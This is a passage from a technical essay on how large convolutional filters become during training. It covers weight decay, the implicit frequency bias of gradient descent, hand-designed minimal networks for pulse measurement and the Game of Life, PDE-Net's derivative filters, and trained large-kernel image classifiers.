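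How much weight decay widens a filter in practice depends on λ, and 0.1 is large. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Faghri, 2022) used 0.0001 for an ImageNet classifier and 0.0005 for smaller networks. With λ = 0.0001 in the four-tap example, the outer weights would be only about 0.0005, so the widening would be negligible. However, this example can understate the effect of weight decay in a deep classifier. In the formula, the matrix C is the curvature of the squared error, meaning how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from the target. In a deep classifier, the curvature of the network's own loss takes its place. Wherever that curvature is well below λ, even a small penalty reshapes the filter.

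Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. MobileNet was trained with little or no weight decay on its depthwise filters, so any surplus weights in those filters must come mostly from another cause.

### Directions the data barely constrain

Some changes to a filter don't affect the training error, so gradient descent doesn't remove the corresponding part of the filter's random initial values. With a squared error, each step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so the weights can only move in directions that are combinations of the training inputs.

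Suppose that all the training signals are straight lines across a five-tap window and the task is to output their slope. Any filter that satisfies the two moment conditions does this perfectly, which leaves three of the five degrees of freedom undetermined. Every input is a combination of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), so gradient descent can only change the weights by combinations of these two vectors. If all the weights start at zero, training ends at the ramp [−2, −1, 0, 1, 2]/10, the only such combination that gives the correct slope.

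This is an instance of a general result, which Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) restate in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. If a linear regression has more weights than examples, gradient descent that starts at zero, or elsewhere in the span of the inputs, yields the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. So the ramp can emerge with no noise in the data and no weight decay.

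Networks start from random weights, however, and the random part outside the plane survives. For example:

| | Five weights |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.20, −0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Part of the start that training cannot change | 0.16, −0.37, 0.20, 0.07, −0.06 |
| Filter after training | −0.04, −0.47, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14 |

The last row is the ramp plus the unchanged part. Its weights sum to 0 and its first moment is 1, so it makes no errors on the training signals. The 0.20 in the middle is there only because of the random start. A run with a different start would leave different values, so training the network several times is a simple way to find such leftovers.

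By the same argument, training a 7×7 kernel only on flat, tilted planes of brightness leaves 46 of its 49 directions unchanged. Real images are far more varied, so few directions are completely unconstrained, but many are nearly so. If a pattern has variance c in the data, each step of size η multiplies the remaining deviation along it by 1 − ηc (absorbing a constant factor into η). The largest variance limits the step size, so deviations along low-variance patterns shrink slowly. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels, the largest variance in a long window is about 360 times the smallest. At a step size of one over the largest variance, reducing the slowest deviation to 1% of its initial size takes about 1,700 steps. With a correlation of 0.99, the ratio is about 40,000 and the same reduction takes over 180,000 steps. Deviations along finely alternating patterns shrink slowest,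 so what remains of them in the kernel looks like grain.

Weight decay eventually removes these leftover random weights. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it takes 100,000 steps to shrink a leftover to 37% of its starting value in a direction that does not affect the loss. Weight decay therefore makes a filter look larger by spreading the useful weights over correlated taps, and smaller by removing random weights that serve no purpose.

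### What stacked convolutions add

When many solutions fit the data equally well, the training method's implicit bias determines which one the network reaches. In linear regression, for example, the bias can be toward the weights with the smallest sum of squares. Gunasekar and colleagues found that adding a convolutional layer changes the bias, even if the layer doesn't let the network compute anything new.

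They studied a network without ReLUs that takes a one-dimensional signal of D pixels. It has one or more convolutional layers, each with a single filter of D taps that wraps around at the ends of the signal, followed by a weighted sum of all the positions. Since every layer is linear, the network is equivalent to multiplying the pixels by a list of D numbers, the predictor β, and adding up the results. The sign of the output assigns the signal to one of two classes. If one predictor separates the training examples perfectly, in general so do infinitely many others.

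For a linear classifier, gradient descent converges in direction to the predictor with the smallest sum of squared coefficients among those that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the same holds for fully connected linear networks of any depth with one output. With a convolutional layer in front, the quantity minimised is instead the sum of the absolute values of the predictor's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the sine waves that make it up. Minimising that sum works like an L1 penalty, so the predictor ends up with few frequencies.

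The derivation is short for a network with one convolutional layer. Convolution multiplies frequency responses, so at each frequency the coefficient of β is the product of a coefficient u from the filter and a coefficient v from the final weighted sum. Many pairs have the same product. The pair with the smallest |u|² + |v|² has |u| = |v|, and its cost is then

|u|² + |v|² = 2|uv| = 2|β̂|

where β̂ is the Fourier coefficient of β at that frequency. Adding up all frequencies gives twice the sum of the absolute coefficients. The predictor that needs the least squared weight in the two layers is therefore the one with the smallest such sum. The remaining step, which takes up most of the proof, is to show that gradient descent ends up there without any explicit weight decay. With L layers in total the cost per frequency becomes L·|β̂|^(2/L), which favours few frequencies even more strongly. For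 more than two layers, the theorem only guarantees a stationary point of this cost, which need not be the minimum.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a signal of 16 pixels. All three predictors below have a sum of squares of 1, so a plain linear classifier treats them as equally costly:

| Predictor | Sum of absolute Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|
| A single tap | 4 |
| The two-tap difference [−1, 1]/√2 | 3.59 |
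| A sine wave of one frequency across all 16 pixels | 1.41 |

In this kind of convolutional network, small filters need more squared weight than large ones. The network can represent the sine wave with about 40% of the squared weight it needs for the two-tap difference.

The theorem is about frequencies, so it takes a separate argument to show that few frequencies imply many taps. Suppose β has N non-zero taps and M non-zero Fourier coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no squared coefficient can exceed N/D times the sum of squares of β. The M squared coefficients add up to that sum, so M·N must be at least D. A predictor on 16 pixels with two non-zero coefficients therefore has at least eight non-zero taps. At the minimum, |u| = |v| everywhere, so the layer's own filter has the same non-zero frequencies as β and must also have at least D/M non-zero taps.

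### Does the allotted window matter?

Filters in real networks are much narrower than the image, and Gunasekar and colleagues point out that this can change the bias. In *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (2021), Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar studied one convolutional layer with K taps followed by a weighted sum. For each predictor, they asked how small the sum of squared weights can be in a network that computes it.

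With K = 1 the value is 2√D times the length of β (the square root of its sum of squares), so using few frequencies does not lower it. With K = D it is twice the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients, as before. There is no simple formula for sizes in between, but Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the value never rises as K grows, and that K taps can lower it by a factor of at most √K compared with one tap. For any predictor, a one-dimensional window of three taps therefore gives a value within a factor of 1.73 of that at K = 1. The bias towards few frequencies is weak in small windows and grows with the window.

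This network is useful for studying filter size because its smallest sufficient filter has only one tap. The final weighted sum has a separate weight for every position, so it can perform the whole operation by itself. Training nevertheless uses the other taps. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, analysed such a network with two taps and a single training example. The filter becomes an average if neighbouring pixels of the example are positively correlated, and a difference if they are negatively correlated. The weights are harder to describe for more than two taps, but Yun and colleagues report that the length of the filter increases with the number of taps allotted.

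For one training example x, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights uses the filter that passes as much of the energy of x as possible, because the final layer can then have smaller weights. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, as in the weight-decay example, the best four-tap filter is about (0.49, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49). It passes 3.5 times as much energy as a single tap with the same sum of squares. This filter uses all four taps, even though the task doesn't require any spatial filtering.

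Jagadeesan and colleagues also trained networks with ReLUs and biases, which their theorems don't cover, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The sum of squared weights at the end of training was about 10.6 with a 1×1 window, 4.9 with 3×3 and 3.9 with 8×8, so the networks did use the additional taps to keep their weights smaller overall. With a 3×3 window, the sum stayed between 4.945 and 4.948 for one to eight output channels. This is in line with their proof that, for linear networks with one input channel, extra output channels don't reduce the sum of squared weights needed. The experiment used only 128 images and two classes, far fewer than ImageNet.

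With several input channels and full-width filters, the penalty is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the square root of the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients across channels. Once one channel uses a frequency, using it in the others adds less to the penalty. This should make the filters for different input channels resemble one another, at least in the frequencies they contain, though Jagadeesan and colleagues prove it for the predictor and not for the filters of a deep classifier.

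### How far the linear theory reaches

The theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues assumes that the training error goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. It describes the limit of infinite training, but actual training stops long before that. Faghri trained a two-layer linear convolutional network on artificial data and found a small gap between the result and the predicted solution. He ruled out numerical errors and attributed the gap to finite training time, with the scale of the starting weights and the learning rate also contributing. He could close the gap for signals of two pixels by tuning the starting scale, but the right scale was harder to find for 100 pixels. He also notes that the original theory may be missing a condition.

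*Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) describes how linear convolutional networks learn the main patterns of variation in a dataset during training, one after another, in rapid stages. The network uses only the strongest frequencies of each pattern to tell the classes apart. This agrees with the bias towards few frequencies, but does not assume endless training. In the experiments, deep non-linear networks also learned in stages, but they picked up structure that the linear analysis misses.

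Recent work has filled some gaps in the linear theory. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2026) proves that, under a mild condition on the data, the weights always converge to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The result covers filters of any width trained with the squared error, and it treats training as a continuous motion instead of a series of steps. The proof treats stacked filters as products of polynomials, the same rule that turns [−1, 1] applied twice into [1, −2, 1]. The theorem does not determine which filter training arrives at. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) studies the geometry of the same continuous motion.

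*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies the step-by-step training used in practice, including steps based on random subsets of the data. Each layer of a diagonal network multiplies each coordinate by its own number. A full-width convolutional network takes this form when written in terms of frequencies. The analysis finds that, for networks with more than two layers, step-by-step training has a bias similar to that of continuous training.

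*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) examines a different source of bias that also depends on window size. Gradient descent with a fixed step size is unstable where the loss curves too sharply, so it can settle only in flatter regions, which restricts the functions the network can learn. In the convolutional networks the paper analyses, the strength of this restriction depends on how many inputs each unit receives, whether or not the units share weights. The choice between a 3×3 and a 7×7 window therefore affects which solutions training can reach, as well as the number of weights to be learned.

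Gunasekar and colleagues don't expect their exact result to hold in networks with ReLUs, pooling and many parallel filters, but they do expect the bias there to be at least related to sparsity in frequency. A ReLU can also keep training from finding the smallest solution even when the network has exactly enough weights for it, a problem that none of these linear results address.

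## What do networks learn when the smallest solution is known?

For a few small tasks, researchers have found weights by hand that solve the task, and have also trained a network of the same design on it. We can then check how close training comes to the smallest solution, and how much larger a network has to be before training finds any solution.

### One filter that measures a pulse

The simplest of these tasks is the pulse problem of Dagès and colleagues, in which a network must output the half-width, or radius, of a pulse in the middle of a row of 32 samples. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the pulse differs from the background by at least 0.2. They blur each signal slightly and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. The network has a single five-tap filter, a ReLU and a read-out, which is a weighted sum with 32 weights. The filter and the read-out each have a bias, so the network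 has 39 trainable numbers.

Dagès and colleagues chose five taps by judgement rather than calculation. They thought three would give the filter too little flexibility and more than five might make it too complex to interpret.

The theory was developed after the network was trained, to explain its weights. It assumes infinitely fine sampling, no noise or blur, and a pulse that is always brighter than its background. Under these assumptions, the filter has to be an unbiased derivative, meaning its weights sum to 0. With an averaging filter, every response that passes the ReLU would depend on the brightness of the signal. A second derivative would produce upward and downward peaks at both edges of the pulse, too close together for the read-out to keep one and discard the other. These arguments are informal, and the paper says that a formal proof is lacking.

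A derivative filter responds only at the edges of the pulse, with an upward peak on the left and a downward peak on the right. If the pulse has brightness f and the background has brightness b, the peaks have heights α(f − b)/2 and −α(f − b)/2, where α is the filter's gain. Each peak is 2Δ wide, where Δ is the size of the filter's support. The heights depend on the contrast f − b, but the estimate of the radius must not depend on it.

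The bias and the ReLU remove this dependence on contrast. If the bias b_h is zero or negative, only the left peak passes through the ReLU, and its height still varies with the contrast. If the bias is too large, the ReLU cuts nothing off, at least for faint pulses. A bias between 0 and αδ/2, where δ is the smallest contrast in the data, avoids both problems. The flat parts of the signal then equal b_h, and the downward peak always falls below zero, where the ReLU cuts it off. This leaves a notch of depth b_h at the right edge of the pulse, whatever the contrast.

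The read-out only has to locate the notch. Its weights must be zero on the left half of the signal, to discard the peak there, and must fall in a straight line on the right half. The notch removes a small piece of that line from the sum, and the value of the piece depends on where the notch is. If weight decay also keeps the read-out weights as small as possible, the line crosses zero halfway along, and the final bias is the mean radius, 1/4 of the signal's length:

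a(1/2 + r) = (1/4 − r)/(2Δb_h)

Here a is the read-out weight at distance r to the right of the centre. (The paper's own final formula divides only r by 2Δb_h, which doesn't agree with the equation before it.)

The same design works on a row of ten pixels with the two-tap filter [−1, 1]. Take a background of 2, a pulse of 5 and a half-width of two pixels:

```
signal            2     2     2     5     5     5     5     2     2     2
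[-1, 1]           0     0     3     0     0     0    -3     0     0
add a bias of 1   1     1     4     1     1     1    -2     1     1
ReLU              1     1     4     1     1     1     0     1     1
read-out weight   0     0     0     0     0   1.5   0.5  -0.5  -1.5
```

The weighted sum is 1.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, and adding the final bias of 2.5 gives 2, the correct answer. Raising the pulse's brightness from 5 to 9 changes the 4 in the ReLU's output to 8, but its read-out weight is zero, so the answer stays at 2. The answers for half-widths of 1, 3 and 4 are also exactly right, so two taps are enough for clean signals.

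The theory identifies the trained filter as a derivative but doesn't explain the value of any one tap, although the abstract says the paper accounts for "every single value taken by the weights of the model". The derivation uses only the filter's gain and support, so any five weights with a suitable sign pattern and the same gain and support would do equally well. Even the gain is arbitrary, because doubling the filter and its bias doubles the ReLU's output, and halving the read-out weights cancels the change. Noise, blur and weight decay can all affect the tap values, as the linear calculations for derivative filters showed. Dagès and colleagues report no networks with two or three taps, so we don't know how much the extra taps reduced the error on noisy signals.

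The researchers trained networks on clean, unblurred signals of up to 256 samples. The filter kept its five taps as the signals got longer, so it covered a shrinking fraction of the signal, as the theory assumes. The trained weights closely resembled the designed ones, apart from some oscillation in the read-out, which the researchers suspect comes from rounding the radius to whole pixels.

### When the pulse may be dark

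The same network fails if some pulses are darker than their background. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in pixels, for networks trained and tested at each noise level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Pulse always brighter | Pulse brighter or darker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| 0.04 | 1.07 | 1.73 |

Even a perfect method would have an error of about 0.29, because the true radius varies continuously but the pulse covers whole pixels. Always guessing the mean radius would give an error of about 3.7. Removing the noise halves the networks' error when the pulse is always brighter, but lowers it by only an eighth when the pulse can be brighter or darker.

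The ten-pixel example explains the failure. For the dark pulse 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, the ReLU's output is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1. The notch is now on the left, where the read-out weights are zero, and the peak is on the right, where they are nonzero. The network outputs 4 instead of 2, and 6 if the contrast rises from 3 to 7.

A wider filter would not help, because the ReLU can cut off only one of the two peaks. Dagès and colleagues solve the problem on paper by adding a second layer whose filter has a single tap of −1, followed by the same bias and another ReLU. In the example, the output becomes a single 1 at the right edge for the bright pulse and a single 1 at the left edge for the dark pulse. The V-shaped read-out 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 then gives 2 for both. Replacing the ReLU with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, solves the problem in a single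 layer.

### Disks, and filters to spare

Dagès and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions, with disks in 32×32 images. A network with one filter learned an oriented edge detector. When the disk was always brighter than the background, the large read-out weights lay within a cone on one side of the image. The network appears to measure the radius along one direction, as in the one-dimensional case, and to average it over a quarter of the disk's outline.

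They also trained networks with 4 and 16 filters side by side. The errors, again in pixels, were:

| Filters | Disk always brighter | Disk brighter or darker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.684 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 0.646 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 0.640 | 1.75 |

When the disk was always brighter, fifteen extra filters lowered the error by about 6%. The paper gives one error value for each network and no spread over repeated runs, so this small improvement is uncertain.

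Many of the filters were near-copies of one another. The 4-filter network trained on bright and dark disks had edge detectors with almost the same orientation, and the 16-filter network had two groups of them at right angles to each other. Both networks had two such groups when trained on bright disks only. This surprised Dagès and colleagues, who expected random orientations because a disk looks the same from every direction. They suggest that slightly rotated copies may recover finer detail than filters with very different orientations, but they did not test this.

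Most of the other filters were averages with much smaller weights than the edge detectors. A few had shrunk almost to zero, and in one of them every weight was below 10⁻⁹. The likely cause is a dead ReLU. If a filter's output plus its bias is negative for every training image, the ReLU always outputs zero, so changing the weights doesn't change the error, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero.

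Near-copies can still be useful. With bright and dark disks, using four filters instead of one cut the error by a third, even though one of the four had shrunk to zero and the edge detectors among the others had nearly the same orientation. Each filter has its own bias and read-out weights, so the channels can partly cancel one another's dependence on contrast. How they do so is unclear, and the error is still far higher than that of a single filter on bright disks alone.

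### The Game of Life

Training found the designed solution to the pulse problem, but it usually doesn't find the one for John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next step.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give a network that follows these rules exactly. It has two 3×3 filters with biases and ReLUs, and a 1×1 layer that combines their outputs:

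```
first filter      second filter     1×1 layer
1   1   1         1  1  1           -10 × first + 1 × second,
1  0.1  1         1  1  1           then a ReLU
1   1   1         1  1  1
bias -3           bias -2
```

A last layer with a sigmoid pushes the result towards 0 or 1. The network has 25 weights and biases in all, and each further step of the game needs another 23. We can check the design on the cases that matter:

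| Cell now | Live neighbours | First filter, after ReLU | Second filter, after ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Live | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Live | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Live | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

Two filters in a layer can look almost the same and both be necessary. The two filters here differ only in the centre tap, and their cosine similarity (which is 1 for filters of identical shape) is 0.95. But replacing the first with a copy of the second would break the network, because both would then measure only the total number of live cells in the 3×3 patch. A total of four can mean a live cell with three live neighbours, which survives, or a dead cell with four, which stays dead.

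The first filter has one more tap than necessary. If its centre were 0 instead of 0.1, the result for a live cell with three neighbours would be 2 instead of 1, and the sigmoid would still map it to "alive".

### How often training finds the solution

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 copies of the minimal network from random weights, each on a million random boards of 32×32 cells. Three of them (4.7%) ended with perfect accuracy, the criterion for success. No minimal network succeeded for two or more steps of the game.

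Wider networks succeeded more often. For one step, more than half the runs succeeded once each layer had three times the minimal number of filters, giving the network 85 weights and biases. Two steps required four times the minimal number. For three to five steps, even 24 times the minimal number did not make training reliable.

The minimal network was also sensitive to small changes in its starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of one successful run, flipped the sign of a single weight and trained again. About 20% of these runs failed, and with four to six flips more than half did. Adding a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to every starting weight made 36% fail. These starts were still much better than random ones, which fail about 95% of the time. The trained weights were more sensitive to a sign flip than the starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon flipped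 one sign in the trained weights and resumed training, about 90% of runs failed to recover.

One proposed explanation for why extra width helps is the lottery-ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks whose random starting weights happen to suit the task. Such a "winning ticket" could reach the full network's accuracy if trained alone. A larger network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to include a winning ticket. The other weights may be unnecessary after training, but nobody could have identified them beforehand.

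The hypothesis could explain these results, but a rough calculation shows that it would have fitted almost any improvement. If the triple-width network were three separate minimal networks, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.953³, or 13%. But it has six 3×3 filters and three 1×1 filters, which we can combine into 45 different minimal networks. If each were an independent ticket, the probability would be 89%. The actual success rate was above 50%. A direct test would be to look for a winning ticket by pruning a wide network and retraining what was left, but Springer and Kenyon did not do this.

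### Better data and other activation functions

The fraction of live cells in the training boards also affects how often networks succeed. Springer and Kenyon varied it at random from board to board in their main experiment. When they fixed it at 0.35, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, about three times as many as at 0.3 and twice as many as at 0.4. They suggest that the best fraction is the one that leaves the most cells alive after one step, since such boards contain many of the cases that the network must tell apart. They put this fraction at about 0.38, but calculating it from the rules for cells away from the border gives 0.36, which is closer to the best value they found.

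Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, kept the network minimal and designed the training data. They drew one 64×64 board by hand. One quarter contains the most informative patterns, and the other three are its mirror images, to encourage symmetric filters. They compared training on this board with training on an endless supply of random boards in which 38% of the cells were alive. They also tried replacing the first ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function. Their networks have no sigmoid layer, so one step takes 23 weights and biases.

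They tested ten versions of gradient descent. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, out of 100, for Adam:

| Task | ReLU, random boards | ReLU, designed board | Tanh, random boards | Tanh, designed board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 24 | 25 | 89 | 96 |
| Two steps, using the same 23 weights twice | 8 | 25 | 44 | 81 |
| Two steps, with 46 separate weights | 2 | 2 | 15 | 68 |

For one step, changing the activation function helped far more than designing the board, but for two steps the board made a large difference too. More free weights did not always make training easier. For two steps with random boards, the network that used the same 23 weights twice succeeded about three times as often as the one with 46, or four times as often with ReLUs. Neither network ever learned three steps.

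Even with ReLUs and random boards, Bibin and Dereventsov found a success rate of 24% for one step, compared with 4.7% in the original study. They used a different error measure, larger boards and a learning rate tuned for each case, and any of these might account for the gap. They chose each learning rate by its success on the same data used for the final results, so their percentages are probably somewhat too high.

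In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) attribute the training failures to the ReLU. They kept the 25-weight design and tried ten activation functions. None of the 16 runs with ReLUs succeeded, while 25% of runs did with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Squaring the filter's output succeeded in 94% of runs, as did SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero. All 128 runs succeeded with a quadratic function whose coefficients were trainable. With a leaky ReLU whose slope was trainable, 124 of 128 runs succeeded, and all 128 did when the weights of the 1×1 layers were frozen at their random starting values. Freezing those weights left 23 trainable numbers, fewer than in the ReLU network that almost never learns.

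Ahmed and Davis conclude that a well-chosen activation function can achieve what others achieve by making the network larger. But the size of the smallest possible network also depends on the activation function. Suppose a single filter has 1 for every neighbour, 1/2 at the centre and a bias of −3. Cells that should be alive in the next step give −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and all others give at most −1 or at least 1. After squaring, the first group is at or below 0.25 and the second at or above 1, so a threshold separates them. One 3×3 filter is therefore enough with squaring, and the spare filter in a network with two may explain part of the high success rate. But one filter is also enough with the absolute value, and networks that used it succeeded in only half the runs, so a spare filter doesn't guarantee success.

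The two replies also report different results for tanh. It never worked for Ahmed and Davis, who used it after both layers with a learning rate of 0.001. Bibin and Dereventsov used it only after the first layer, with a tuned learning rate of 0.03, and it worked in 89% of their runs with Adam and random boards. How much larger than minimal a network must be to learn the Game of Life therefore depends on the data, the activation function and the training method.

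### Filters that must remain derivatives

In both of these tasks, nothing but the training error and weight decay restricted the filters. PDE-Net, the network of Long and colleagues that learns physical equations from data, instead forces each filter to remain a particular derivative. Its task is to watch a quantity u change over time, predict how it will go on changing, and find the equation behind the change. In the main test the equation was

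u_t = a(x, y)·u_x + b(x, y)·u_y + 0.2·u_xx + 0.3·u_yy

where u_t is the derivative in time. The equation describes a substance that flows and spreads at the same time, for instance a pollutant in a river.

The network predicts u at the next time step by applying one filter for each derivative up to the fourth order, multiplying each result by a coefficient that varies from place to place, and adding the products to a local average of u. It learns the filters and coefficients together. Moment conditions fix what each filter does to lowest order, and training sets the remaining weights. The 16 filters together have 259 free weights with 5×5 windows and 643 with 7×7 windows.

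Long and colleagues compared PDE-Net with two variants. In one, every moment was fixed, so the filters were standard finite differences and only the coefficients could change. The other had no moment conditions. PDE-Net predicted the future much better than the variant with fixed filters, especially with 7×7 windows, and the unconstrained variant predicted better still. But the researchers couldn't read the equation from the unconstrained variant, because they didn't know which filter stood for which derivative.

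This is because only the sum of the filters, each multiplied by its coefficient, affects the prediction. If two filters p and q have coefficients 2 and 3, the network could instead use p + q and q with coefficients 2 and 1, since 2(p + q) + q = 2p + 3q. Without further conditions, nothing in training favors one way of dividing up the sum. For a linear equation like this one, the sum is more informative than any single filter, because we could add up the weighted filters at each point and calculate the moments of the total, which would give the coefficients of the equation directly. Long and colleagues looked only at the separate coefficients.

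They attribute the unconstrained version's better predictions to its larger number of trainable weights. That seems doubtful, since the moment conditions remove only 141 of about 17,000. Unlike the constrained version, the unconstrained one also didn't start training with finite-difference filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conditions.

Widening the window from 5×5 to 7×7 made the predictions reliable for about ten times as long, but it did not make the learned coefficients more accurate. Building in the knowledge that the equation contained no derivatives above the second order made the coefficients more accurate but the predictions slightly worse. The extra filter weights evidently improved the predictions without helping to identify the equation.

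The moment conditions do not guarantee that each coefficient means what it appears to mean, either. In the original PDE-Net, the filter for u_x has to be accurate only to first order, so its output may also include some u_xx. The two-tap filter [−1, 1] has an error of (h/2)·u_xx. In this experiment the grid spacing h was about 0.126 and the coefficient a reached about 5, so such a filter would add up to about 0.3 to the apparent coefficient of u_xx, whose true value is 0.2. The learned coefficients were close to the true ones, apart from some oscillations, perhaps because training started from more accurate filters. In PDE-Net 2.0, Long and colleagues require at least second-order accuracy, which prevents this kind of mixing. They also combine the derivatives using a new network that only adds and multiplies, so a reader can write out the learned equation as a formula, even if it contains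 products such as u·u_x.

Later work returned to unconstrained filters. Cheng and colleagues' solver learns all its filter weights, multiplies each output by a data-dependent factor between 0 and 1, and mixes the results in another convolution. They report up to 44% lower error than leading methods that learn to solve such equations, many of which combine information from the whole grid at once. Since the rival methods differ in many other ways, we can't tell from this figure how much of the gain comes from freeing the weights. They also describe their filters as corresponding directly to finite differences. But nothing in the design requires a filter's weights to sum to 0, so we would have to check the moments of each trained filter before calling it a derivative.

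## How far do filters spread when the window is large?

Nobody has worked out the smallest filters for classifying photographs, so we can't compare a trained classifier with a designed one as we could for the Game of Life. But we can train a network whose filters have far more taps than it seems to need and measure how many end up with substantial weights. We can also look at how accuracy changed when designers changed the window size.

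### From 11×11 to 3×3 and up again

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had 11×11 filters in its first layer and moved them across the image four pixels at a time. When Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus plotted these filters in 2013, they saw very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between. They also found artefacts in the next layer, which they blamed on the large steps. They cut the window to 7×7 and the step to two pixels.

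In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman used 3×3 windows throughout their network, VGG. Three 3×3 layers in a row have the same receptive field as one 7×7 layer, but need only 3 × 9 = 27 weights for each pair of channels instead of 49, and apply three ReLUs instead of one. Small windows then dominated for years. *Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023) attributes this to their computational efficiency in deep networks, and *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) mentions their fast implementations on graphics processors.

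A few designs kept larger windows. *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023) lists Inception, which stacked 1×7 and 7×1 filters, and the Global Convolutional Network of 2017, which used strips up to 25 taps long. The strips improved segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. But Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* that the strips lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

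Vision transformers revived interest in large windows. These networks use attention, a weighted sum over other parts of the image, with weights that depend on the image. The Swin Transformer restricts attention to windows, but these are at least 7×7. *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, which introduced ConvNeXt, tried depthwise filters of 3×3, 5×5, 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 and found that the benefit of increasing filter size levelled off at 7×7, including in a larger model.

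Ding and colleagues used filters as large as 31×31 in a network called RepLKNet. Because the filters were depthwise, enlarging them from 3×3 to between 13×13 and 31×31, depending on the stage of the network, added only 10.4% to the weights and 18.6% to the arithmetic. In *More ConvNets in the 2020s*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) then reached 51×51 with a network called SLaK to test whether convolutional networks would keep improving beyond 31×31.

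### Filters as wide as the feature map

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *As large as it gets*, trained standard classifiers with filters as wide as the feature map. They learned each filter's frequency response because a single filter for a 56×56 map would have 3,136 taps, which would be impractical to learn directly.

A Fourier transform splits the feature map into sine waves. For each wave, a small auxiliary network takes the horizontal and vertical frequencies and outputs one factor per channel. The layer multiplies the waves by these factors, and an inverse transform turns the result back into a feature map. The factors are complex numbers, so they can shift a wave as well as strengthen or weaken it. Training adjusts only the auxiliary network, so a wider filter needs no more weights. The inverse transform of the factors gives the filter's taps.

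The modified networks were about as accurate as the originals on ImageNet. For example, the modified ResNet-50 reached 79.65%, compared with 79.13% for the original, and the modified ConvNeXt-tiny reached 81.83%, compared with a published 82.52%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, most of the modified networks were slightly less accurate than the originals.

To measure how far a filter spreads, Grabinski and colleagues calculated how much of its weight lies in a central square:

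share(s) = Σ|k| inside the central s×s square / Σ|k| over the whole filter

The published formula has no absolute value signs, but they are probably implied, since this share needs them for the same reason as the variance V. Unlike V, it doesn't multiply faint weights by their squared distance. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among a layer's filters. Some of the results were:

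| Network and data | Part of the network | Largest possible filter | Filters after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | first stage | 56×56 | main patterns 5×5 or 7×7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | last stage | 7×7 | main pattern a single tap, the next one wider |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | highest resolution | 112×112 | mostly small, but about 15% at least 56×56 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | first stage | 16×16 | main patterns within 3×3 |
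| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | second stage | 8×8 | 19% larger than 3×3, mostly 7×7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | last stage | 4×4 | within 3×3 |

On ImageNet, most filters were not much larger than 9×9. The exceptions included some filters in the middle stages of ResNet-50 and in the first stage of DenseNet-121. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's 7×7 window is close to the best size for ImageNet, but that no single size suits every filter.

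The network here has ReLUs, and gradient descent does not adjust its filter weights directly. It therefore violates two assumptions of the linear theory of Gunasekar and colleagues, which might otherwise lead us to expect filters with many taps.

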